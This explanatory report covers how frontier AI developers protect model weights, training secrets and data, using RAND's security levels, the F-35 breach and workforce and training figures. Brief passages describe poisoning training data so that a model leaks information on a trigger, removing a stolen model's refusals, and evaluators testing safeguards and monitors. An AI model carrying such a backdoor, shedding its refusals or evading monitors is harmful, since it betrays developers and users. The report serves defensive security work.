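# Training security specialists to protect advanced AI systems

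## What do these specialists protect, and from whom?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold files and knowledge that competitors, criminals and governments have reason to steal. Protecting these assets is a young branch of information security. It borrows most of its methods from the defence of ordinary company networks, but its practitioners must also defend against foreign intelligence services, which few engineers have done before. A handful of small programmes now train people for this work. What they should teach depends on what the assets are and how strong the expected attackers are.

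### Weights, secrets and data

The best-known asset is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, devoted a report to them, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and later work on AI security borrows much of its vocabulary. RAND's reasoning was partly economic. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI a reported $78 million, and training Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the finished model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

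The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, made this point in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A developer can watch for misuse only while people use the model through the developer's own service, and anyone who has the weights can train away the model's built-in refusals. In a well-known leak in 2023, someone published the weights of Llama, a language model from Meta, and nobody could take the copies back. Nevo does not count the leak as a major security failure, because Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway.

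Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen that method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. How much a thief gains depends on whether they have the chips, data and capable engineers to use a stolen method, which takes much more than using stolen weights.

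Developers also hold their models' training data, which is rumoured to exceed ten terabytes for GPT-4. Much of it comes from the public web or commercial sellers, so developers never have sole control over it, as they do over weights. An attacker may also prefer to alter the data rather than steal it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an adversary who plants material in the training data so that the finished model reveals internal information when given a certain trigger. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) adds that covert sabotage might at first show only as slightly poor performance, while the developer keeps putting time and computing power into a damaged model.

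These differences decide what a defender does all day. Weights are files, and a developer can keep them in few places. Most people who work with a model never need to read the weights themselves, so the developer can make them go through software that answers requests without handing over a copy. The sheer size of the files helps too, since moving terabytes out of a building or a network tends to leave traces. (Practice lags behind: in May 2025, according to Thiergart, some researchers still kept weights on their laptops.)

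Secrets are hard to contain because the same training method may exist as code on a laptop, a design document, a chat thread and an engineer's memory, and each of these can leak separately. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Protecting data is a different task because an attacker may alter it without taking anything, so the defender has to show that it hasn't changed.

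### Thirty-eight routes and five classes of attacker

Security engineers start with a threat model, a written account of what they protect, who may attack it, by which routes and with what means. RAND's 2024 report is in effect a shared threat model for AI model weights. RAND searched for real cases and interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, senior staff of frontier developers and two specialists in insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. The report lists a route of attack if there was evidence that somebody had used it against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that never became public.

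RAND identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four categories, with 15 vectors between them, cover what RAND calls digital cybersecurity: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten backup copy. The other 23 vectors are further from ordinary security work. Seven involve physical entry, from a planted USB stick to a military takeover of the building. Five target people, through bribes, extortion or steering a candidate into a job. Another five apply only to AI systems, such as reconstructing a model from a large number of its answers. Three go through suppliers, and the last three cover eavesdropping, reading signals that hardware gives off, and getting into networks that have no internet connection.

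RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the class of attacker it should stop. The figures below are the ceilings RAND set in 2024, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint unchanged.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
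| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but real access |
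| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The steps between classes are uneven. From the third class to the fifth, the staff grows a hundredfold and the budget a thousandfold. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each mount more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year. Only operations of the fifth class are rare, limited to the handful to which a state gives its highest priority. RAND accordingly words its claim for SL5 more cautiously, saying that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, while one at SL5 "could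 plausibly be claimed to" do so.

Insiders and criminal groups are both in the third class because stopping either takes a similar investment, though the measures overlap only in part. Nevo uses a calculation to show why insiders matter so much. Suppose a developer lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98% sure that each one will stay honest. If their choices are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or a little over a third, so a leak is more likely than not.

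To match attack vectors to security levels, RAND asked its experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each vector in one operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. A defensive measure then belongs to the lowest level at which some attacker has a realistic chance of using the vector it blocks. The experts judged eight vectors to be probably beyond the first three classes and within reach of the fourth or fifth. These vectors matter a good deal for training because an engineer can spend a whole career defending against criminals without needing to plan for any of them.

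RAND's benchmarks also cover the security team. At SL2 a developer needs qualified staff available at all times. At SL3 some of them should have concrete experience with advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups, often state-backed, that stay inside a network for months or years. At SL4 the team needs more of that experience, people who have dealt with intelligence agencies, and the ability to find software flaws that nobody has disclosed.

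All of this rests on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but far less on the upper levels, where some thought that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker and others thought that no system could seriously hinder an operation of the fifth class. The scores are rough averages of these opinions. RAND suspects that they are too low, because the public record contains only operations that were discovered and disclosed. RAND presents the levels as a means of calibration, not as a full standard or a compliance test. The order of the levels is probably sound, but the exact contents of SL4 and SL5 are much less certain, and a course that taught them as settled would overstate their certainty.

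### The F-35 and its suppliers

Although RAND remarks that most security experts will recognise most of the attack vectors it lists, an older case from the arms industry suggests that a good corporate engineer needs more than some extra reading to work at the top two levels.

In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had been copying design data for the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter, an American stealth aircraft and the Pentagon's most expensive programme. The intruders had got in through the networks of two or three contractors, and signs of intrusion went back at least to 2007, according to Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*, which relayed the story. eWeek reported that they took several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics.

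The World's *A huge intelligence screw-up turned the government and private companies into cyberwarfare partners* (2014) reports that the attackers deliberately targeted contractors. Contractors generally defended their computers less well than the military defended its top-secret networks, the most sensitive of which had no internet connection. Air force investigators were not sure which company was the source. It could have been Lockheed Martin, the lead contractor, or Northrop Grumman or BAE Systems, its two main subcontractors, or any of more than a thousand other firms.

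China is strongly suspected of the theft. The *Journal*'s unnamed sources pointed to China, Pentagon officials replied that there was no proof, and the Chinese embassy denied the accusation. In June 2013 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, admitted to a Senate hearing that adversaries had used stolen F-35 data. He did not name them, but Breaking Defense (2013) wrote that the culprit was "almost certainly China". Accounts of the damage also differ. In 2009 officials said that the most sensitive data was safe on a computer with no internet connection, but Fortune (2017), citing National Security Agency documents leaked by Edward Snowden, wrote that Chinese hackers had compromised top-secret F-35 data. Kendall worried more about the unclassified material. According to Alexander's *Theft of F-35 data let rivals catch up*, he told the senators that its theft let rivals develop their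 own stealth aircraft faster.

Several habits of corporate defence fail against an operation like this. The ordinary security engineer protects one company's network, largely by making it a harder target than other companies so that criminals go elsewhere. An attacker who wants the designs of a particular aircraft can only go to other firms that hold them. Here there were more than a thousand such candidates, and no single company's security team could see them all. A frontier developer is in a similar position with its cloud providers, chip suppliers, contractors and the outside software its code depends on.

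Corporate defenders also tend to judge an attack by its price. If an undisclosed flaw in a web browser costs $500,000, they may reasonably assume that no criminal will use it on them. RAND warns against reasoning this way about states. A state agency has usually paid for its tools already and reuses them, so one more target costs it little. State intrusions can also last longer. The F-35 intruders had been active for about two years before the public heard of them. An engineer who has only handled incidents that the team found and closed within days has had no practice looking for someone who has been inside since before the engineer was hired.

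According to Pentagon officials in 2009, the department's best protection was to keep its most sensitive data off the internet. AI developers can do this only in part, because they sell online access to their models, and the weights have to be on the machines that answer customers' requests. In 2024, RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

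Nobody has published the budget or staff of the F-35 operation, so it is unclear whether it belongs in the fourth class or the fifth. It is also limited evidence on its own, but there have been other such operations. Starting in 2019, a group that Nevo links to Russia's foreign intelligence service tampered with software updates from SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates. The attackers selected more than 200 of them for closer attention and went unnoticed for about 14 months.

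### Where developers stand

It is hard to say how far frontier developers are from stopping such attackers because, as Thiergart noted in May 2025, none of this is public. She estimated that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were well below all of these levels. She had good access as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, which brings staff of AI developers together with data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security officials. But she was also arguing for a cause, and her estimate is now well over a year old.

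Other statements narrow the range only a little. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's undated account of the project, says that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5, and that on the present path AI systems will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches that level. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures that the lower levels require for algorithmic secrets, but those are a different asset. None of these statements is an independent check of any developer.

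Developers are probably prepared for criminals, less consistently for insiders, and not yet for a state that has made them a priority. So a newcomer can learn SL2 and much of SL3 on the job from colleagues who have done the work. Few workplaces in the industry, perhaps none, could teach SL4 in full, and AI companies have no SL5 practitioners to learn from.

### A standard for the highest level

RAND outlined SL5 and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published in March and updated in June, is an attempt to turn that outline into requirements that a developer can plan and build for. Frontier developers, government partners and security experts worked on it together over several months. Its threat model starts from RAND's fifth class, state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion, and its target date is 2028/2029.

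The aim is to keep the highest level within reach, whether or not developers decide to adopt it. The SL5 Task Force's goal was for American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so. That is possible only if the slow preparations are complete before they decide.

The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A control here is a measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. An overlay adds to the catalogue or adjusts it for a particular use, and leaves the rest unchanged. The drafters chose this form because high-security organisations have long used the catalogue, and because an overlay makes it easy to see what SL5 requires beyond established standards. The current version has 43 controls in 10 families.

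To reach SL5, a developer would need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines as well as these 43. Later editions are to map those baseline controls in detail, beginning with the rules that the US Department of Defense applies to cloud systems holding classified information. The text is version 0.1, and its drafters expect to revise it considerably. They list open questions, including staff vetting, and concede that some requirements come close to what only governments can now do, so private effort may not be enough. The text gives teachers a useful overview of the problem, but the practices it describes have not yet been tested.

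The drafters began with facilities, hardware and workforce because these take the longest to prepare. A developer can change its software settings in an afternoon, but it cannot build a new kind of data centre or buy specially verified hardware in the few months between a warning and an attack. Similarly, a developer that decides in 2028 to move to SL5 within six months will need engineers who started learning the work well before then.

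## Why are so few of these specialists found outside the AI developers?

Frontier developers need engineers who can defend model weights against a foreign state, and so do the organisations that check the developers' defences, write the rules for them, and secure the chips and buildings they rent. These other organisations struggle to find candidates because the work suits people in mid-career, who tend to have good jobs already at a developer, a large cloud company or a government agency, and because ordinary security courses cover only part of it. There are also few posts to fill, because customers rarely pay for protection against states.

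### Employers and their tasks

Two overviews describe the demand outside the developers: *AI security*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, and *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, by Abbey Chaver of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Chaver calls the shortlist a "relatively shallow" investigation and a personal view. The table below draws on both overviews and adds auditors.

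| Employer | What it needs these specialists for |
|---|---|
| Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing new models before release and advising on security policy |
| Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Attacking a model's safeguards, and the systems that monitor it, to see whether they hold |
| Policy research organisations, such as RAND | Turning a broad goal, such as preventing the theft of weights, into proposals that engineers can build |
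| Standards bodies and groups such as the SL5 Task Force | Writing requirements precise enough for a developer to follow or a law to adopt |
| Auditors | Comparing what a developer claims about its security with what it has built |
| Data-centre operators | Protecting the networks and buildings that hold weights, and proving which training runs the machines carry out |
| Chip makers | Designing chips that reveal tampering and can prove their identity or location |

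In Chaver's account, a policy research organisation sets a goal and sketches solutions, a technical organisation makes them usable, and sales, standards or regulation then spread them. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, first publicly promoted the idea that AI chips should be able to prove their location. The US government's AI action plan mentioned the idea, and Nvidia later developed it as a feature of its chips. Chaver finds the policy organisations the most mature, and several can take on more staff. Technical organisations outside the developers are scarce, and many published proposals have nobody to build them. These technical organisations need engineers who can secure everything from the chips to the training software, and others who can attack the result as a state would.

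Legislation is beginning to create work for auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. If such audits extend to the protection of model weights, an auditor will have to judge whether a developer's defences would stop an attack by a national government, which is hard to do from a checklist.

In other areas of security, employers do seem to hire when the law requires it. SANS, an American company that sells security training, asked organisations how regulation had changed their hiring. *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) reports that the share needing more specialists for new roles rose from 23% to 53% in a year. The size of the effect is uncertain because 5% of respondents said that regulation had not affected their hiring at all, but 38% chose "no impact" when asked which specific rules had affected it.

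Governments also need these specialists. According to Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), a US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release. Officials can use that time to examine the model, and depending on the kind of access, they may also hold a copy that they have to protect from theft.

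### What the workforce surveys measure

Security employers have complained of a staff shortage for years. ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals, used to estimate the shortage by subtracting the number of people working in the field from the number that organisations said they required, but it left that estimate out of its latest study. *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (ISC2, 2025) surveyed 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers online in May and June 2025. For the second year running, they rated the need for critical skills above the need for more people, and 59% reported critical or significant skills needs in their teams, up from 44% a year earlier. The most common need was AI, at 41%, followed by cloud security at 36%.

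SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reported a similar result. Its survey had 947 respondents, most of them security leaders and more than half of them in North America. They had to choose between "not having the right staff" and "not enough staff". Sixty percent chose the first, up from 52% in 2025. The forced choice exaggerates the contrast, because a team can lack both. SANS sells courses and ISC2 sells certificates, so both gain when employers decide to train the people they already have.

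Cisco's report comes from a consortium of 11 companies, including Google and Microsoft, and uses job advertisements as well as a survey. In the G7 countries, the share of security postings that listed AI skills doubled in a year, from 14.2% to 28.5%. The consortium also found that, between October 2025 and March 2026, the median advertised salary in US security postings that required AI skills was 14.9% higher than the median in all US security postings. Advertised salaries do not show what people were actually paid, and part of the difference may be due to seniority or jobs in expensive cities rather than AI skills.

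All three studies describe companies that want to use AI in their security teams or to secure the AI tools they have bought. In Cisco's breakdown of postings that mention AI agents, for example, 55% list Python, a programming language, and 46% list skill in writing instructions to a model. The security of AI models, listed in 42%, sounds closer to the subject, but at a bank or a hospital it may only mean keeping hostile input away from a chatbot. None of the published questions was about protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service, so a rise in these figures is weak evidence about the supply of people who could do that.

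The nearest thing to a count of the narrower group is Chaver's own estimate. Chaver listed the organisations working on a handful of problems and guessed how many people at each had contributed. The problems are:

- keeping models confidential and free from tampering
- controlling who may use them
- verifying what large computing facilities are used for
- putting AI systems to work without having to trust them
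- preventing, detecting and stopping AI systems that run without authorisation

About 120 people had done significant work on these, the equivalent of perhaps 40 to 60 full-time workers. Chaver estimates that 30 to 40 people contribute to work such as implementing SL5 and drafting security rules for developers. One to five work on containing AI systems that run without authorisation. By comparison, 150 to 200 people work on protecting critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks.

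This estimate is rough, and it does not separate the developers' employees from everyone else. Chaver acknowledges that it probably misses independent and unpublished research. It also counts only work aimed at the most extreme risks from AI, so it might leave out a cloud company's hardware-security team that protects the same machines every day. Still, an estimate built up organisation by organisation is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Probably dozens or low hundreds of people do this work, while ISC2 alone has more than 265,000 members and associates.

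### What the developers offer

Outside organisations need the kinds of specialists who are hardest to recruit. Chaver thinks the field is most short of mid-career security engineers from frontier developers, very large cloud companies or national security work, and of people who know AI training systems in depth. 80,000 Hours has a similar list: infrastructure security, verification, hardware, and the rare engineers who have long security experience and also understand machine learning well. Even ordinary companies have trouble finding senior people. In SANS's survey, 27% of organisations named experts with more than 15 years' experience as the hardest level to recruit, while only 4% named beginners. More than half of senior hires took six months or longer.

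Competition for these people is also growing. SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) reports from the consortium's data that postings with senior titles grew by 65% in the six months to March 2026, and postings with junior titles by 5.9%. A small evaluator that wants someone with ten years' experience competes with the employers posting these senior jobs as well as the AI companies.

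AI developers can pay more than almost any other employer. The 80,000 Hours guide gives no figures, but it says that frontier companies "pay a lot", that government roles pay less than other security jobs, and that non-profits and small companies can often match ordinary security salaries, which it describes as surprising. An engineer may therefore be able to move from a bank to a non-profit evaluator without a pay cut, but would probably earn much less at a public institute than at a developer.

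Developers can also move people in numbers that no outside organisation could match. Anthropic's security team reportedly grew from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. In 2026 the company reportedly moved about 150 of its product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is more people than Chaver's estimate for the whole field, but the two groups are hardly comparable because much of reliability and privacy work is unrelated to stopping spies.

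Working conditions probably also matter. According to 80,000 Hours, many of the outside organisations are small and have few staff with practical security experience, so a newcomer must be able to work alone, with little feedback, on things that may never be used. Someone who has spent ten years in a large security team may miss having colleagues who can judge their work. At an AI developer, they would have such colleagues and would be protecting real model weights.

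Nationality narrows the choice further. Most of the important work is in the United States, with Britain second. 80,000 Hours advises candidates to keep open the option of a security clearance, which is government permission to see classified material. Some of the people who best understand how states attack learned it in secret work and cannot share it freely.

### What ordinary training supplies and omits

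Most security engineers qualify through courses and certificates designed for a mass market, from certifying bodies such as SANS, CompTIA and ISC2. In SANS's survey, 64% of organisations used certificates to check skills, making them the most common method, while degrees ranked last among hiring priorities at 17%.

Many job descriptions draw on the NICE framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It describes security jobs by their tasks and the knowledge and skills each task requires, so that employers and teachers can use the same terms. SANS found that 40% of organisations use it to define roles, up 11 percentage points from a year earlier, and 34% use its European counterpart, the ECSF. The NICE framework now has a competency area for AI security, and Cisco's report advises educators to tie their courses to it.

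The NICE framework's shared vocabulary helps a small programme show employers how its graduates compare with other candidates. But the framework groups skills by job, while RAND's security levels group defences by the attacker they should stop. A course can therefore cover every task in a NICE role without showing whether its graduates could work at SL2 or SL4.

The skills ordinary employers want only partly match those this field needs. After AI and cloud security, ISC2's respondents most often lacked skills in risk assessment, application security, security engineering, and governance and compliance. 80,000 Hours recommends experience in national security, hardware security, cryptography, network security, red-teaming (attacking a system to test its defences) and threat modelling. But some of the cloud skills employers want also apply directly to protecting model weights. Half of the ISC2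 respondents concerned with cloud skills wanted people who could design secure cloud systems, and 35% wanted people who could manage who has access to what.

Ordinary training gives a specialist much of what SL2 and SL3 require. It is weaker on hardware and on how intelligence services operate, which companies outside defence seldom need to understand. Instructors on general courses also have little reason to spend long on most of the attack routes in RAND's list that fall outside digital security.

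New certificates may close part of the gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026) reports that ISC2 is preparing a certificate in AI security and has founded a coalition of employers, standards bodies and government representatives to help companies describe and fill AI security jobs. The coalition planned its first meeting for November 2026 and hopes to finish its first toolkits by spring 2027. Scott Beale, ISC2's chief executive, said that hiring needs remain uncertain and that a bank still describes these jobs very differently from a hospital. If large employers cannot yet agree on what an AI security job is, an exam for the much rarer job of defending model weights against states is probably some years away.

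### Grants, fellowships and placements

Charitable funders have responded mainly by funding career changes. Security engineers can apply to Coefficient Giving's fund for career development and transitions if they want to contribute but have no particular job or project yet, need to fill gaps in their skills, or are preparing to found an organisation. A separate programme takes proposals for new organisations and substantial projects. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving also accepts applications to run security workshops and training, and Chaver mentions an interest in paying for courses that teach security engineers about AI risk.

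Other schemes help people who have an idea for a company or a non-profit. 80,000 Hours names Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures and Coefficient Giving's incubator. It also lists ARIA, a British government research agency, and Longview Philanthropy as grant-makers in AI security. People who would rather study first can apply for week-long AI security bootcamps or for research fellowships, including one from Heron, which also advises security professionals on their careers. Anthropic has a fellowship too, so some of these routes start inside an AI developer.

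A different kind of response is to place technical people in government, where laws are written. TechCongress, which places technologists in the offices of the US Congress, has an AI Security Fellowship. A fellow can tell a committee whether a draft requirement can be met or audited, though the job does not involve configuring data centres. Chaver sees a need for people in this role who can write usable standards and laws, explain the problem to congressional staff and regulators, and revise their proposals in response to feedback.

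These schemes lower the cost of moving, mostly for a limited time. A grant can cover the months an engineer spends studying or looking for a job, but it does not make up the difference in salary over the following ten years, and it cannot create a job that no institute or company can afford. The schemes also depend on few funders. Coefficient Giving funds career changes, new organisations and an incubator, so a change in its priorities would affect several parts of the field at once.

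### Are budgets the real shortage?

Some figures suggest that a shortage of money limits employers more than a shortage of candidates. In ISC2's survey, 30% of respondents said they could not find people with the skills they needed, 29% said they had no budget to hire enough people, and a further 10% could find the right people but not afford them. SANS found that budgets were the main obstacle to closing skills gaps, at 36%. ITPro's *Rising threats and under-resourcing for cybersecurity is taking a toll* (2026) reports that 55% of European professionals in a 2026 survey by ISACA, another professional association, called their teams underfunded. More than half expected no increase in their budgets over the following year, according to ITPro's *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack* (2026).

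The job market strengthens this objection. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from the recruitment firm CyberSN, counted 235,786 US security postings in the first nine months of the year, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) described this as a four-year low. Cisco's consortium, by contrast, found that postings in the G7 countries had grown by 9.5% in the six months to March. Both counts may be right, because CyberSN used a different collection of advertisements, covered only one country and included later months. But a fall of a quarter in advertised demand is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of security staff in the United States. In ISC2's survey, 32% of respondents at the largest organisations also reported layoffs in their security teams.

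ISC2's *2026 Security Training Trends* (2026) found, however, that nearly three-quarters of large organisations had increased their budgets for security training, and 47% of security leaders named AI as the most pressing skill that their training addressed or would address. ISC2's two surveys together suggest that some companies cut posts and spend more on training in the same year.

All of this is indirect evidence about these specialists. A laid-off compliance analyst cannot quickly move into hardware security, although a weak job market may well make experienced engineers more willing to retrain. 80,000 Hours says that the whole field is short of people, and that someone with security experience can start applying at once and might be hired sooner than expected. It also says that small organisations can pay ordinary security salaries. If so, lack of money is not the main reason existing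 posts stay empty, except perhaps in government. However, both 80,000 Hours and Chaver are trying to attract people to the field, and neither says how many vacancies there are or how long they take to fill.

Budgets probably limit the number of posts outside the developers, while the scarcity of experienced people limits how well anyone can fill them. Chaver notes that there can be a wide gap between what customers will buy today and the protection that SL5 requires. A start-up that depends on sales will probably build what ordinary companies want, leaving grants, governments and the developers themselves to fund defence against states. Extra grants without extra training would mostly raise salaries for the same engineers, and if training expanded without new posts, the graduates would go to the developers.

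### Would they do more good inside the developers?

That last outcome may not be bad. Developers hold the weights, and only their own staff can change who has access to them or rebuild the systems that store them. Chaver calls security work at a frontier developer the most direct way to contribute, and 80,000 Hours considers protection from outside attackers especially suited to work inside a developer. An outside engineer can spend two years on a device that no developer installs. Chaver acknowledges this risk and thinks the success of outside technical organisations depends heavily on whether developers can easily adopt their products.

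A developer's security team has to deal with immediate problems first. Chaver describes its work as urgent and short-term, and sees a role for outsiders in trying out solutions that developers will need later. A team still finishing SL3, for example, has little time for the slow preparations for SL5. Outside work has also changed what developers do. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cite RAND's report on model weights, which Chaver regards as a voluntary industry standard.

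Some of these jobs cannot be done by the developers' own employees. An auditor on the developer's payroll is not independent, and a government that relies on the developer's staff to assess a new model has to trust the developer about the result. A treaty between states to limit or pause AI development would also need outside specialists, because neither side would accept inspectors employed by the company under inspection. 80,000 Hours argues that such a treaty would be very hard to reach if the parties could not verify what the others were building and running.

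Another reason to spread the specialists out is that attackers can get in through suppliers, as the F-35 intruders did. An engineer who improves security at a data-centre operator may protect several developers at once.

Engineers can move between developers and outside organisations during their careers. Chaver lists experience at a frontier developer among the backgrounds that outside organisations need most, so a few years at one may be the best available preparation for auditing or standards work. But it is hard to get people to leave once they are used to the pay. A graduate's first job is therefore a poor measure of a training programme's success, because someone who joins a developer in 2027 may become the auditor that Illinois needs in 2030, or may never leave.

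## Is it better to teach AI to security engineers or security to AI researchers?

Few people start out knowing both AI and security. A course can admit security engineers and teach them how developers train and run AI models, or it can admit AI researchers and teach them how attackers break in. The choice affects how long the course has to be and where its organisers look for applicants. The few existing programmes differ in their choice, and one of them, the AI Security Bootcamp, switched from AI researchers to security engineers between its first and second classes.

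### The case for security engineers

In its guide, 80,000 Hours favors teaching AI to security engineers because it thinks most people can pick up the necessary AI knowledge much more easily than they can build enough security skill. The AI knowledge is mostly conceptual and includes how a model is structured, how training works and which suppliers a developer depends on. An engineer can learn it alone or on the job, and most roles require little of it on the first day.

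Security also requires the habit of looking for ways any system could fail and thinking like an attacker. People acquire this habit through practice, and 80,000 Hours thinks the problems are too urgent to wait for AI specialists to develop it. The guide adds that most leaders in AI safety have little hands-on security experience, and some propose ideas without noticing that security engineers have already worked on them.

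The SANS *Group Purchasing* page describes a programme for people with no security work experience. It consists of three courses, each taking three months and roughly 150 hours of study, for a total of about 450 hours over nine months. A four-week bootcamp that teaches eight hours a day, five days a week, would provide only 160 hours. Even the full SANS programme prepares people for a first job in security, which demands far less than working on the SL4 team that RAND describes. An experienced security engineer can add a week of machine learning training, but no course can give an AI researcher ten years of experience dealing with intruders.

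80,000 Hours makes this judgement without supporting data, in a guide that encourages security professionals to apply. The claim is plausible for people who will defend networks, buildings and hardware, but less so for people who will redesign the systems in which researchers train and study models.

### The case for AI researchers

AI researchers know how a developer works from day to day, including when a training run saves copies of the weights, which teams take those copies for testing, and which experiments need more than the model's answers. If a security engineer put the weights behind software that returns only text, most staff would hardly notice, but the people who study the model's internal workings would have to stop their work. They would ask for an exception or quietly keep a copy of the weights somewhere else. A researcher who had learned some security could predict this and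 propose a design that both sides could accept.

The loss of research speed matters because developers compete with each other. If a defence adds a day to every experiment, managers will be tempted to weaken it or put it off. Security engineers can measure such delays once a system is running, but an AI researcher is more likely to predict them beforehand.

There is some evidence that experienced security teams lack this knowledge. Trail of Bits, a security company, wrote in *Announcing AI/ML safety and security trainings* (2024) that its clients' security teams had gaps where machine learning meets computer security. But the company was selling a course to fill those gaps, and it wrote this more than two years ago. Some employers also want more than a conceptual grasp of AI. One employer, in a job advertisement quoted in SecureWorld's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Cybersecurity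 Careers*, asks for five or more years in security engineering, experience building and launching generative AI products, and skill with machine-learning tools such as PyTorch. A security engineer with a week of AI training would not qualify, though one advertisement shows little about the market.

Researchers can also improve security without changing jobs. A researcher who understands why model weights should not be on a laptop, and keeps them off, removes one route of attack and may persuade colleagues to do the same.

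The better choice depends on the job. Finding an intruder who has been in a network for a year takes long experience in security, while deciding how a research team should access its own models takes knowledge of the research. Since the shortage is worst among experienced defenders, a programme with a dozen places that aims to protect model weights from states should probably give most of them to security engineers. Short security courses for researchers are also worth running, mainly to help them work with security staff and judge security proposals.

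### Whom the bootcamps admit

The AI Security Bootcamp first ran in London in August 2025. Its announcement, *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (2025), invited AI safety researchers and engineers who were just starting to learn security. Applicants needed to know Python and to have worked with deep learning, the method behind current AI models, for instance by training or testing a model. A security background was optional, and the organisers expected a mix of students and professionals. They offered 20 places over four weeks, with an optional project in the last week.

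For the second class, in Singapore in April 2026, the organisers wanted experienced security professionals and offered 10 to 12 places over seven days. In one version of the announcement, they asked for at least five years of hands-on security work. In another, the *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore call for applications*, they left out the number of years and encouraged people strong in one of the course's areas to apply even if they did not meet every criterion. The organisers welcomed experience with PyTorch but did not require it, because participants would learn the basics of AI from material sent beforehand.

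Another class for security professionals was scheduled for 4–10 October 2026 in San Francisco, according to *Open Thread 447*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

The similarly named *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security*, from AI Security Forum, still takes the other approach, teaching security to people who want to move into AI security or bring more security knowledge to their current work. It requires no security background, though the organisers expect most participants to be comfortable with programming, basic networking or a command line.

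| Course | Length | Intended participants | Knowledge required | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Bootcamp, London, August 2025 | Four weeks | AI safety researchers and engineers | Deep learning and Python | 20 |
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore, April 2026 | Seven days, plus preparation | Experienced security professionals | Security, but no AI | 10–12 |
| AI Security Bootcamp, San Francisco, October 2026 | Seven days | Security professionals | Security | Not given |
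| Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security | Two to six weeks | People moving into AI security, or using it in their current work | No security background | Not given |

The Singapore organisers wrote that security professionals need a course because traditional security training omits the new ways in which AI systems can fail or be attacked, and because most teaching on AI security concentrates on applications, for example on tricking a chatbot into ignoring its instructions. That does not explain why they stopped recruiting AI researchers. They may have found in London that four weeks was too short to teach security from the beginning, or they may have concluded that employers wanted experienced people. The first explanation would be valuable evidence for the 80,000 Hours view, so it would help if the organisers published what the London class could and could not do by the end of the course.

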